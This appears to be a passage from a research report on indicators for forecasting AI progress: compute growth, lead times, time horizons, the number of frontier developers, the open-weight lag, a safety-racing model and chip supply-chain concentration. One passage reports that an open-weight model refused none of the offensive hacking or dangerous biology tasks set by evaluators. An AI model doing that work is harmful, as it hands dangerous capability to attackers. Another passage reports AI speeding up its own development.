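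It is also too early to tell whether the 2.5-fold rate is holding. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026. A single quarter can also overstate growth. Josh You (2026), in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimates that the number of Google chips shipped rose 65 percent in one quarter, while their combined computing power doubled because the newer chips were more powerful.

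### Spending at Anthropic and OpenAI

Individual developers have grown faster than the industry. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been growing about threefold a year.

Spending can grow faster than the compute it buys. About half of Anthropic's $9.9 billion third-quarter bill for compute and infrastructure was for short-term capacity, which cost considerably more than similar capacity under multi-year contracts, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). If the short-term capacity cost twice as much, the company got about $7.4 billion worth of compute at long-term prices. The bill also rose from 48 to 58 percent of revenue in one quarter, and a company can't keep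 increasing that percentage for long without outside money.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data-centre power tripled in both 2024 and 2025, but that its computing power grew about fourfold a year because newer chips do more with the same electricity. In 2025, Epoch AI had estimated that OpenAI's compute was growing only 2.2-fold a year, based on a rise in spending from about $6 billion to $13 billion. A growth rate for "compute" therefore needs a unit, and figures in dollars, megawatts and operations per second can't be combined into one series.

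### METR's doubling time

Capability growth has been less steady than growth in training compute. METR measures capability by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Cotra (2026) recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that time horizons on software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Growth was a little under fourfold a year at the older rate and is about tenfold at the newer one. Projected over five years, the two rates would give time horizons that differ by a factor of more than 100.

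In January 2026, when the best model had a time horizon of about five hours, Cotra, who works at METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60 percent range of 15 to 40. The older trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she raised her median in case the trend had accelerated. Less than two months later, METR estimated 12 hours for a newer model, with a 95 percent range of 5.3 to 66, and Cotra concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative. Kinniment and colleagues later found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, close to her original median. But METR had switched to new, harder tasks by then, so this result doesn't establish that her original forecast was right.

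Measurement error is probably not the main reason for the faster doubling. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a plausible systematic error could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor does not affect the growth rate. However, METR may have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, a bias that ErnestScribbler could not test and that could affect the doubling time.

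The growth rate of time horizons is thus well measured but not stable. One likely reason is that AI now does some of the research that improves AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and reports METR's conclusion that AI's own contribution probably caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much AI is speeding up its own development.

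If better models speed up the work that produces better models, the growth rate tends to rise, and a forecaster should not expect it to return to its old level. Some inputs are growing at rates that can't last. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was recently doubling about every month. A year at that pace would be a 4,096-fold increase.

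### Lead times

A lead time is the time between planning a project and using what it produces. AI software can improve within weeks, but new hardware requires buildings, power plants and chip factories, whose construction times change slowly. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated lead times for different amounts of investment by a single developer.

| What the developer has to do | Compute investment | Lead time |
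|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Significantly upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI argues that these delays will slow the growth of compute. Nobody knows how much profit a thousandfold expansion would bring, so investors prefer to expand about tenfold and see what the resulting models earn before deciding whether to continue. Each tenfold expansion adds about a year to the next lead time, so investors wait longer for those results. In Epoch AI's projection, OpenAI's growth of 2.2-fold a year would have produced a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times delay it to around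 2035.

The size of this delay is very uncertain. The same article later gives eight months per tenfold expansion as its main estimate and four as a plausible one. The timeline also depends on the starting growth rate. At 2.2-fold a year, $15 billion worth of compute grows to $1 trillion worth in 5.3 years, but at the threefold rate of OpenAI's more recent spending, it takes 3.8 years. Developers also may not have to wait for revenue if benchmarks become good enough to predict it.

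Companies can sometimes shorten lead times too. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, while Epoch AI considers one to two years typical at that scale. Companies can also apply for permits before they have the money to build. Financing may be easier to get than is assumed in the argument. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's expansion as a test case and concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Recent spending growth at Anthropic and OpenAI shows no sign of the predicted slowdown so far, although most of the investments in the bottom half of the table have not produced anything yet.

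Chip factories are harder to build faster. American ones took about 2.5 years to build between 2010 and 2020, and Epoch AI expects the one that TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips, is building in Arizona to take about three. Even upgrading an existing factory means waiting 12 to 18 months for the machines. Permits take additional time, and federal environmental reviews took an average of 4.5 years between 2010 and 2018. A law could shorten the reviews, but chipmakers would still have to wait for the machines.

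Long lead times can make the near future easier to forecast, because observers can see what companies have started to build. *Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier, 2026) projected that no site would clearly exceed Colossus 2 in computing power until late 2027, after which the record would return to its trend. Extrapolating only the past trend of doubling every seven months would have missed that pause. The same evidence is much less useful for forecasting 2035, since companies have not started on most of the data centres that will be running then.

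### Electricity

According to Epoch AI, the record for electrical power at a single site has doubled every ten months, while the record for computing power has doubled every seven. These rates equal annual growth of 2.3-fold and 3.3-fold, so better chips account for only part of the increase in computing power, and the rest requires more electricity. Large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build.

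New power plants also have to wait for a grid connection. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American project completed in 2008 took less than two years to go from connection request to operation, while one completed in 2023 took about five. These figures cover power plants, not data centres, and leave out the many projects abandoned while waiting. But a data centre that depends on new supply has to wait for that supply to be connected. The wait lengthened over 15 years, so it is a slow variable by this industry's standards, and the direction of change was clear long before the AI boom.

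Announced projects give a misleading impression of how quickly this constraint is easing. Wood Mackenzie's *Newly added US data center capacity slows down considerably in Q4 2025* puts the pipeline of disclosed American projects at 241 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 93 a year earlier, but with only a third of it under active development. Meanwhile, capacity under construction in North America's main markets fell from 6.4 to 6 gigawatts, according to figures in Uptime Institute's *US capacity growth stumbled in 2025* (2026). Those markets probably leave out some of the largest AI sites, such as those in Abilene and Memphis, so total construction may have grown. Still, companies can announce capacity much faster than they can build it, so an indicator based on announcements would mostly measure what they hope to build.

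### Measuring compute as chips diversify

All these growth rates assume that analysts can add up the computing power of different chips. Converting chips to H100-equivalents works best when they have similar designs, because rated speed is then a reasonable guide to how much work each can do. Even then, rated speed is a maximum, and developers usually get 35 to 50 percent of it with well-tuned software and sometimes 10 to 20 percent with less tuning.

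Newer designs make such comparisons harder. Most AI chips spend much of their time moving data between the processor and separate memory chips, so analysts also track the speed of that connection. Groq puts the memory on the processor itself, so its chip has no separate high-bandwidth memory and scores zero on the usual measure, yet it can move data about 15 times as fast as Nvidia's B200. Other companies make chips the size of a dinner plate, or chips that can run only one type of model. A trend fitted to conventional chips is a poor guide to how quickly these designs will improve, because different bottlenecks limit them.

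The choice of measure already matters for conventional chips. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduces an index for inference (running a finished model) that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as speed. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* applies this index to global chip sales. Capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Looking only at raw speed would therefore have underestimated growth in the number of agents the world can run by almost half.

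The problem is still manageable, since Nvidia supplies over 60 percent of AI compute and Google and Amazon supply most of the rest. It would get worse if a new design took a large share of the market. That would also affect rules that depend on hardware measures. American export controls, for instance, use a chip's peak speed and memory bandwidth, so a chip with an unusual design could stay below the limits yet do more useful work than a restricted chip. Analysts building a series meant to last decades should keep counts of each type of chip so they can recalculate earlier years whenever they adopt a better measure.

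### Time for safety work and regulation

A steady growth rate lets lawmakers work out how long a rule will stay relevant. Suppose a legislature sets a threshold at ten times the training compute of today's largest model. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a developer will cross the threshold in about 17 months, and Epoch AI's range of four- to sixfold growth gives 15 to 20 months. The legislature could choose a higher number or have the threshold rise on a schedule. It can't do the same calculation for capabilities with much confidence. This table shows the difference by comparing growth over three years, the time a major law might take to draft and put into effect.

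| Quantity | Growth in one year | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|
| Compute sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | 16-fold |
| Training compute | 5-fold | 125-fold |
| Time horizon at the 2019–2025 rate | under 4-fold | under 64-fold |
| Time horizon at the November 2026 rate | 10-fold | 1,000-fold |

Growth in chip sales also did not predict the acceleration in capabilities. Sales growth fell from roughly sixfold to 2.5-fold a year while time horizons began to double faster. Chips take time to install and developers take time to use them well, so the 2023 surge in sales may have contributed to capability gains two or three years later. One such episode is not enough to tell whether the surge had a delayed effect or none. But an official who took slower chip growth to mean there was more time for safety work would have been badly wrong.

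Faster capability growth shortens the time available for some kinds of work more than for others. AI can help with safety research that consists mostly of experiments on models, and this research also benefits from growing compute if developers devote a constant share to it. Hiring inspectors, passing laws and negotiating treaties still take about as long as before. Mowshowitz argues that, on a naive extrapolation of METR's findings, fully self-improving AI may be less than a year away. METR stresses that much of the evidence has several plausible interpretations. Even if that estimate is much too early, a legislature that needs three years to act should not assume that capabilities will keep growing at the 2019–2025 rate.

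Lead times are more helpful to governments because they determine how much notice officials get. A government that learns of a data centre when construction begins usually has a year or two before it opens, and for a new chip factory it may have four or five. It gets no comparable notice when a developer finds a better training method or moves existing chips from other work to frontier research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their compute. Regular figures on AI's share of research and the division of compute could reveal an acceleration that chip sales do not. Anthropic would be measuring itself, though it plans to give outside evaluators access to check the numbers.

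## The number of frontier AI developers

Governments can monitor AI more easily if three organisations can build the strongest models than if thirty can. The number of frontier developers also matters to two opposing arguments about risk. One is that many developers will race each other and neglect safety, and the other is that a few developers will gain too much power. Neither argument includes a method for counting developers, and counts for 2025 and 2026 range from two to 28 depending on the method.

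### Counting by training compute

The simplest method is to count every developer that has trained a model with more than a fixed amount of compute. Epoch AI identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations by mid-2025, and they came from 12 developers. Five of the 12 (Aramco, Huawei, Inflection, Mistral and Nvidia) had no model above 2.2 × 10^25, so a threshold about twice as high would have left seven. Many developers don't disclose their compute, and when Epoch AI infers it from benchmark scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Another 22 models might have passed the 10^25 threshold.

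A count of developers that have ever trained a model above a fixed compute threshold can only rise. Inflection, for example, stays on the list because of models from 2023 and early 2024, regardless of what it has done since. The threshold also gets easier to reach as computing becomes cheaper. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) counts two models above 10^23 operations in 2017, five by 2020, 32 by 2022 and 127 by 2024. The first model above 10^26 appeared in February 2025, and Epoch AI projects about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

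Compute is also an imperfect guide to who has the best models. OpenAI's GPT-5 had the highest score on Epoch AI's capability index when it came out in August 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that training the model took 6.6 × 10^25 operations, below the 10^26 threshold in California's law. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about 4 × 10^24 operations, too few to meet even the lower threshold, although R1 was only about four months behind the best proprietary models.

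Epoch AI also uses a moving definition, under which a frontier model is one of the five largest by training compute when released. The threshold rises as developers train larger models. But the five largest models can come from at most five developers, so this definition could never show that ten organisations had reached the frontier.

### Counting by distance from the best model

A more useful definition, based on performance, counts a developer as frontier on a given date if it has publicly released a model at least as good as the best model that was public six months earlier. The first four rows of this table apply that definition using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The scores come from the versions Epoch AI published in October 2025 and May 2026.

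| Date | Score needed | Developers that qualify | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 122 | OpenAI | 1 |
| End of 2024 | 130 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, DeepSeek | 5 |
| 30 October 2025 | 144 | OpenAI, Google, xAI | 3 |
| 29 May 2026 | 153 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta | 4 |
| 3 December 2026 | different index | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Moonshot, Amazon | 5 |

The last row relies on *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic led the index on 3 December. Models from the Chinese company Moonshot and from Amazon matched scores that the best proprietary models had first reached 93 and 177 days earlier, respectively. OpenAI and Google almost certainly qualify too. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that in October their best models tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on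 another Artificial Analysis index, two points behind Moonshot's.

All these counts are minimums because they leave out developers whose models have no score. In late 2026, for example, Meta, DeepSeek and the phone maker Xiaomi may also have qualified. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) lists all three among the rivals that Moonshot overtook. The series also can't be extended back to 2020, since few models from 2020 to 2022 have been given the same tests. Only the compute record covers those years. It shows five models above 10^23 operations by 2020, so at most five developers had trained models on that scale.

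Eight developers appear in the table, but only OpenAI appears in every row. Several developers qualified narrowly. At the end of 2024, xAI qualified by 0.3 points, and DeepSeek qualified with a model released only five days earlier. Amazon qualified in December 2026 by six days. Anthropic was below the line in October 2025, but it remained one of the largest developers throughout and was back above the line by May.

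Measurement error can also change the count. When Epoch AI revised its scores, the October 2025 count fell from three to two because Google dropped to half a point below the line. Anthropic was then a tenth of a point below the line. A typical score has an uncertainty range about ten points wide, which is larger than the gaps between most of these companies.

The choice of six months matters even more. This table repeats the count with other windows.

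| Date | Within 3 months of the best | Within 6 months | Within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 29 May 2026 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

Two developers were at the front on both dates, while the group within a year of them grew from at least five to at least eight. Two dates are too few to establish a trend, but other observers describe a similar pattern. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American developers with a changing group of dozens of Chinese developers.

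The six-month count changed between every pair of dates, and its membership changed even more, so it is not a slow variable. Since late 2024, a forecaster could still have done fairly well by predicting a count between three and five, but not by predicting which companies it would include. Anyone who tracks this count should publish the company names and at least two time windows alongside it.

### Effective numbers

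The effective number of developers, 10,000 divided by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), avoids a sharp cutoff for which developers count. But it requires each developer's share of some quantity, and the choice of quantity has a large effect on the result.

| What the shares measure | Date | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business relationships of organisations that make models | 2026 | about 360 | 28 |
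| Frontier-model releases, generous cut-off | 2025 | 490 | 20 |
| Usage on the platform OpenRouter | July 2026 | 1,149 | 9 |
| Models above 10^25 operations | mid-2025 | 1,368 | 7 |
| Market for running language models | early 2026 | 2,086 | 5 |
| Frontier-model releases, by country | 2023 | 2,977 | 3.4 |
| Frontier-model releases, by country | January to July 2026 | 5,539 | 1.8 |

The 490 comes from Akimitsu, who uses a sample of 164 models released in 2025. An index of releases weights every model equally, so a company that releases ten mediocre models appears ten times as important as a company that releases a single excellent model. Applying the same method to Epoch AI's 33 largest models gives about seven equal developers instead of twenty. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* gives the figure of 28, counting business relationships regardless of their size.

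Usage is closer to what customers care about. OpenRouter lets programmers send requests to many companies' models through one service, and its largest provider had 19 percent of usage on 20 July 2026. But its data leave out people who use ChatGPT or Gemini through the companies' own apps. Chinese developers had about 66 percent of OpenRouter's usage, which may reflect its price-conscious customers more than the market as a whole.

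*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the HHI of the inference market fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, equivalent to going from 2.2 to 4.8 companies of equal size. OpenAI's share fell from 65 to 34 percent, and DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13 percent within 18 months. The paper calls the 2026 market "moderately concentrated" based on an old US threshold of 2,500 for high concentration, but the market is still highly concentrated under the current threshold of 1,800. The index also changed too quickly to count as a slow indicator, roughly halving in three years, although it moved steadily in one direction.

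The country index is the highest, but its latest value is the least reliable because it rests on only 23 models. A split of 16, 6 and 1 between three countries would produce exactly 5,539, and if two of the 16 had come from the second country instead, the index would be 4,934. In 2025, the last complete year, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models and American ones 68. This puts the index at about 4,100, equivalent to 2.4 countries with equal shares. The conclusion that two countries dominate is therefore well supported, but the apparent jump in 2026 remains uncertain. Counting by country also hides competition between companies in the same country, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

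### The open-weight lag

Counts of developers leave out organisations that can run a strong model but cannot build one. The open-weight lag helps fill this gap. It is the time between the first proprietary model to reach a given score and the first open-weight model to match it.

According to Raschka, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026. It had been 64 days behind when Moonshot released its parameters on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so figures from release days make open-weight models look closer than they usually are. At release, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Amazon's Ergo 175. Companies may also have had better private models earlier, which would make the true lag longer.

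Averages have been steadier than these individual readings. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an overall lag of around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The lag in cybersecurity is longer, at six to seven months in October 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), also found a longer lag in cybersecurity, of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so their figures don't show that the lag grew between mid-2026 and October.

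*How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Developers may tune their models to public tests, or the questions may end up in training data. The private figure is probably a better guide to how far open models lag on unfamiliar work.

The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the best open models are 4.4 months behind the best closed ones in the length of task they can complete. If that length doubles every 5.5 months, the best closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones can. If it doubles every 3.6 months, METR's more recent estimate, they can handle tasks 2.3 times as long.

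The lag limits what a government can achieve by supervising a few companies. If one developer keeps a dangerous ability behind safeguards, anyone with enough chips may have the same ability without safeguards a few months later. The lag has been fairly stable for two years, but it depends on the decisions of very few organisations, and a single company's decision could nearly double it. If Moonshot had kept Kimi K3.1 Pro private, the lag on 3 December could have been anywhere up to 177 days.

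### Racing to the precipice

The best-known argument for tracking the number of developers comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a mathematical model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability c between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking precautions makes a team less likely to win.

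The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, teams don't care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams are then in the same position and choose the same s, so each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e, so the gain is εse/μ. The cost is that the team is more likely to cause a disaster if it wins, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

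s = μ / (en)

If μ is at least en, the formula gives 1 or more, and teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). These choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own. With five teams, μ of 2 and e of 1, every team chooses a safety level of 0.4. Each would prefer that all chose 1, because each would still win a fifth of the time and there would be no disaster.

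More teams make the race less safe because each team is less likely to win. Cutting safety harms a team only if it wins, so a team with a 20 percent chance of winning has less to lose than a team with a 50 percent chance, but it gains the same advantage.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve two other cases. If teams know only their own capability, weak teams take risks to compensate, which strong teams don't need to do. If teams know everyone's capability, the leader chooses less safety when its lead over the second team is narrower. The table gives the risk of disaster calculated from their formulas.

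| Importance of capability (μ) | Enmity (e) | What teams know | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Nothing | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| 2 | 1 | Own capability | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | Everyone's capability | 42% | 53% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | Nothing | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.5 | Own capability | 19% | 25% | 44% |
| 2 | 0.5 | Everyone's capability | 23% | 32% | 45% |
| 10 | 1 | Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
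| 10 | 1 | Own capability | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 1 | Everyone's capability | 10% | 14% | 22% |

When μ is 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk in every case, and halving enmity lowers it or leaves it at zero. Information about a team's own or its rivals' capabilities usually raises the risk, because a team that knows it is weak has reason to gamble and a leader that knows a rival is close has reason to hurry. This complicates the case for having developers publish more about their progress.

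### Where the result weakens or reverses

In the second-to-last row of the table, having more teams lowers the risk instead of raising it. When capability matters much more than risk-taking and teams know only their own capability, only weak teams cut safety. With five teams, it is less likely that all of them are weak, so the winner is usually a strong team that took few risks. Knowing other teams' capabilities can also lower the risk instead of raising it. With two teams and both μ and e at 0.5, the risk is 78 percent if teams know only their own capability and 67 percent if they know everyone's.

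In the no-information formula, the number of teams appears only in the product en, so two teams with an enmity of 1 carry the same risk as five teams with an enmity of 0.4. A merger of many companies into two national projects would reduce n, but it might not reduce the risk if the two governments were more hostile to each other than the companies had been. An indicator based on this model would therefore have to measure enmity as well as the number of developers, and nobody has a good measure of enmity.

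Gan's model of shared danger weakens the result in a different way. In the model, adding developers makes them race harder only if the larger number doesn't itself raise the danger for the industry. That is a strong condition, because more developers can raise the total risk even if each one works just as carefully. If every developer had an independent 1 percent chance of causing a disaster each year, the yearly risk would be about 2 percent with two developers and 9.6 percent with ten.

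The 2013 model also assumes a single race with a single winner. Real developers release new AI systems every few months, and a company that comes second still has customers. Coming second is therefore a smaller loss, which corresponds to a lower e and less reason to cut safety. However, only the winner's precautions matter in the model, while in reality any developer's released system can cause harm. The assumption of one decisive race is more plausible if AI begins to improve itself quickly, because a small lead could then become permanent. The weight that the number of developers deserves depends largely on whether that happens.

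### Too few developers

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage them to merge. Someone worried about concentrated power would want the opposite. Moggi (2026) argues in *The AI Regime* that concentration follows from the technology itself. Developers improve models mainly by using more computing power and data, which favours companies that already have money and infrastructure, and whose advantages accumulate. Akimitsu cites the economist Luigi Zingales for the claim that market power gives a company both the means and the motive to acquire political power, which it can use to protect its position.

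Recent trends among developers don't obviously support Moggi. The inference market became less concentrated between 2023 and 2026. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) finds that developers outside the top 20 increased their share of open-model downloads from 20 percent to more than half, while the shares of Google, Meta and OpenAI fell. Moggi's argument is stronger for infrastructure, where the five largest chip owners increased their share of compute over a similar period. Both trends would be consistent with a growing number of developers all renting compute from the same few companies. In that case, a count of developers would make power look less concentrated than it is.

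The two concerns imply opposite readings of the same indicator. If the number of frontier developers fell from five to two, someone who relies on the race model would usually lower their estimate of the risk from rushed development, while someone who relies on Moggi and Zingales would raise their estimate of the risk from concentrated power. In a single "AI risk" score, these changes would partly cancel out. Analysts should therefore state in advance what they expect a change in the number to mean for each risk.

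### Inferring behaviour from structure

Both arguments rely on inferring how companies behave from how many there are. Economists once did this routinely under the "structure-conduct-performance" approach, which held that a market's structure determines how firms act, and that their actions determine prices and profits. Most have since abandoned it. Akimitsu summarises two warnings from 2019. Steven Berry, Martin Gaynor and Fiona Scott Morton caution against a return to inferring market power directly from concentration, and call for studies of particular industries instead. Chad Syverson stresses that conclusions depend on how researchers define and measure market power.

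The factors that change concentration can also affect developers' behaviour directly. Suppose ten equal developers each spend 5 percent of their compute on safety. A new law requires 15 percent, and seven of them can't afford it and close. The HHI rises from 1,000 to 3,333 and the share spent on safety triples, but the law caused both changes. If a price war had bankrupted the seven most careful developers instead, the HHI would have risen by the same amount while safety got worse, so the index alone can't distinguish the two cases.

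Measured concentration also depends on how the market is defined. Akimitsu cites Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues, who found that concentration in the United States rose nationally between 1990 and 2014 while it fell locally. Akimitsu replies that an index is informative when customers have no substitute for what the market supplies, as with the machines that print advanced chips. This argument is weaker for AI models, since a customer can often switch from one company's model to another's in an afternoon.

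Developer counts could still help with forecasting, since an indicator can predict an outcome without causing it, but they are a poor reason to try to make AI safer by changing the number of developers.

### Evidence on competition and safety

No study appears to measure whether AI developers take fewer precautions when they have more rivals or closer ones. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 consists of anecdotes and comparisons between companies.

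*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) describes an apparent lull in August 2026, when the leading developers seemed to slow down without any formal agreement. The White House was planning to vet frontier models before release, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed an industry body to test them. If the lull was real, competition became less intense while the number of developers stayed about the same, so something other than their number must have affected its intensity. But companies also pause between releases for ordinary reasons, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 about two weeks after Siegler's article.

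Models with similar abilities can have very different safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model was only a few months behind leading American ones on cybersecurity and biology tasks, but it refused none of the offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks that the evaluators set. Z.ai may have skipped safeguards to catch up with competitors. It may also have different priorities, face different laws, or see little point in safeguards that users of an open-weight model can remove.

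A better test would follow the same developers over time. Researchers could record how many days each company tests a finished model before release, and compare releases when a rival was within a few weeks of it with those when it had a clear lead. If testing times were consistently shorter when a rival was close, that would be the first direct support for the race argument. It would also suggest that the distance between the leading developers is a better indicator than their number. The test would require companies to disclose when they finish training each model, which they rarely do.

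## The supply chain for AI chips

Frontier developers can fall behind or catch up within months, but nearly all of them rely on chips from the same few factories. At several steps in making those chips, one to three companies do almost all the work, and some have held their positions for decades.

### From design to finished chip

A company such as Nvidia, Google or Amazon first designs the chip, using software that arranges billions of transistors and checks the design for errors. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens supply about three quarters of this software.

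A factory then builds the circuits on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. The hardest part is photolithography, in which a machine uses light to copy the circuit pattern from a template onto the wafer. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML makes EUV machines. Each has more than 100,000 components, according to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* names TSMC, Samsung and Intel among the customers. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's AI processors.

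Those processors need data very quickly, so memory makers stack memory chips to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make all of it. In the last major step, advanced packaging, TSMC mounts the processor and the memory on a shared base with very fine wiring.

The chain also depends on refined minerals. Manufacturers need pure silicon for the wafers and use gallium compounds in some power and optical components. The table gives Akimitsu's figures as of July 2026 for these steps and for cloud services, through which many developers rent the finished chips.

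| Step | Main suppliers | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 63% (top three) | 1,410 |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | 74% (top three) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | about 57% (largest) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 90% | 8,100 |
| EUV lithography | ASML | 100% | about 10,000 |
| Gallium production | China | 99% | 9,804 |
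| AI chip design | Nvidia | 86% | not available |
| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | 92% in Taiwan | not available |

Concentration generally rises with distance from the final user. But the gallium row uses country shares rather than company shares, which usually gives a higher index. For example, company shares of 57, 22 and 21 percent in memory give an index of 4,174. Grouping those shares by the companies' home countries raises the index to about 6,700, because SK Hynix and Samsung are both South Korean.

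### How reliable the figures are

Akimitsu adds up the squared shares of the named suppliers and leaves out the rest. If the three design-software companies have 31, 30 and 13 percent, this gives an index of 2,030. Leaving out the other 26 percent is equivalent to assuming that it is split among countless tiny firms. If two firms had 13 percent each, the index would be 2,368. The published figures are therefore minimums, if the shares are right.

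Each figure in Akimitsu's dataset has one of four confidence labels. "Measured" figures come from a direct count or an official statistic, such as US Geological Survey data on gallium production by country. "Derived" figures, such as the concentration index for a mineral, are calculated from measured ones. "Modeled" figures are documented estimates with stated assumptions, such as an industry body's shares of cobalt refining. "Proxy" figures stand in for something nobody has measured directly, as cloud revenue does for installed computing capacity.

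Most of the chip figures come from market research. The memory shares are from Counterpoint Research, the packaging and design-software shares from TrendForce, and the cloud shares from Synergy Research Group. Akimitsu warns that several of the chip figures are analysts' estimates rather than audited counts and change from quarter to quarter. Because the index squares each share, errors matter more when one company dominates. If TSMC's share of packaging were 80 percent instead of 90, the index would be 6,400 instead of 8,100. That share also depends on what counts as packaging, since Akimitsu's figure is for CoWoS, TSMC's own process, and companies such as Intel and Amkor offer alternatives.

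The EUV figure doesn't depend on market research, because ASML has no competitors. The 92 percent figure for Taiwan is less reliable than it looks, because Akimitsu's table lists it among 2025 market figures but it comes from a 2021 report.

### Higher prices and lost supply

A dominant supplier can raise its price or stop selling. Akimitsu uses a standard result from economics to show which threat matters more. Let C be the cost of making one unit of a product, p the price of an input and x the amount of it in each unit. The input's share of the cost is

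θ = px / C

If the price rises by Δp and the manufacturer keeps using the same amount, the cost rises by xΔp. Dividing by C gives

ΔC / C = θ × (Δp / p)

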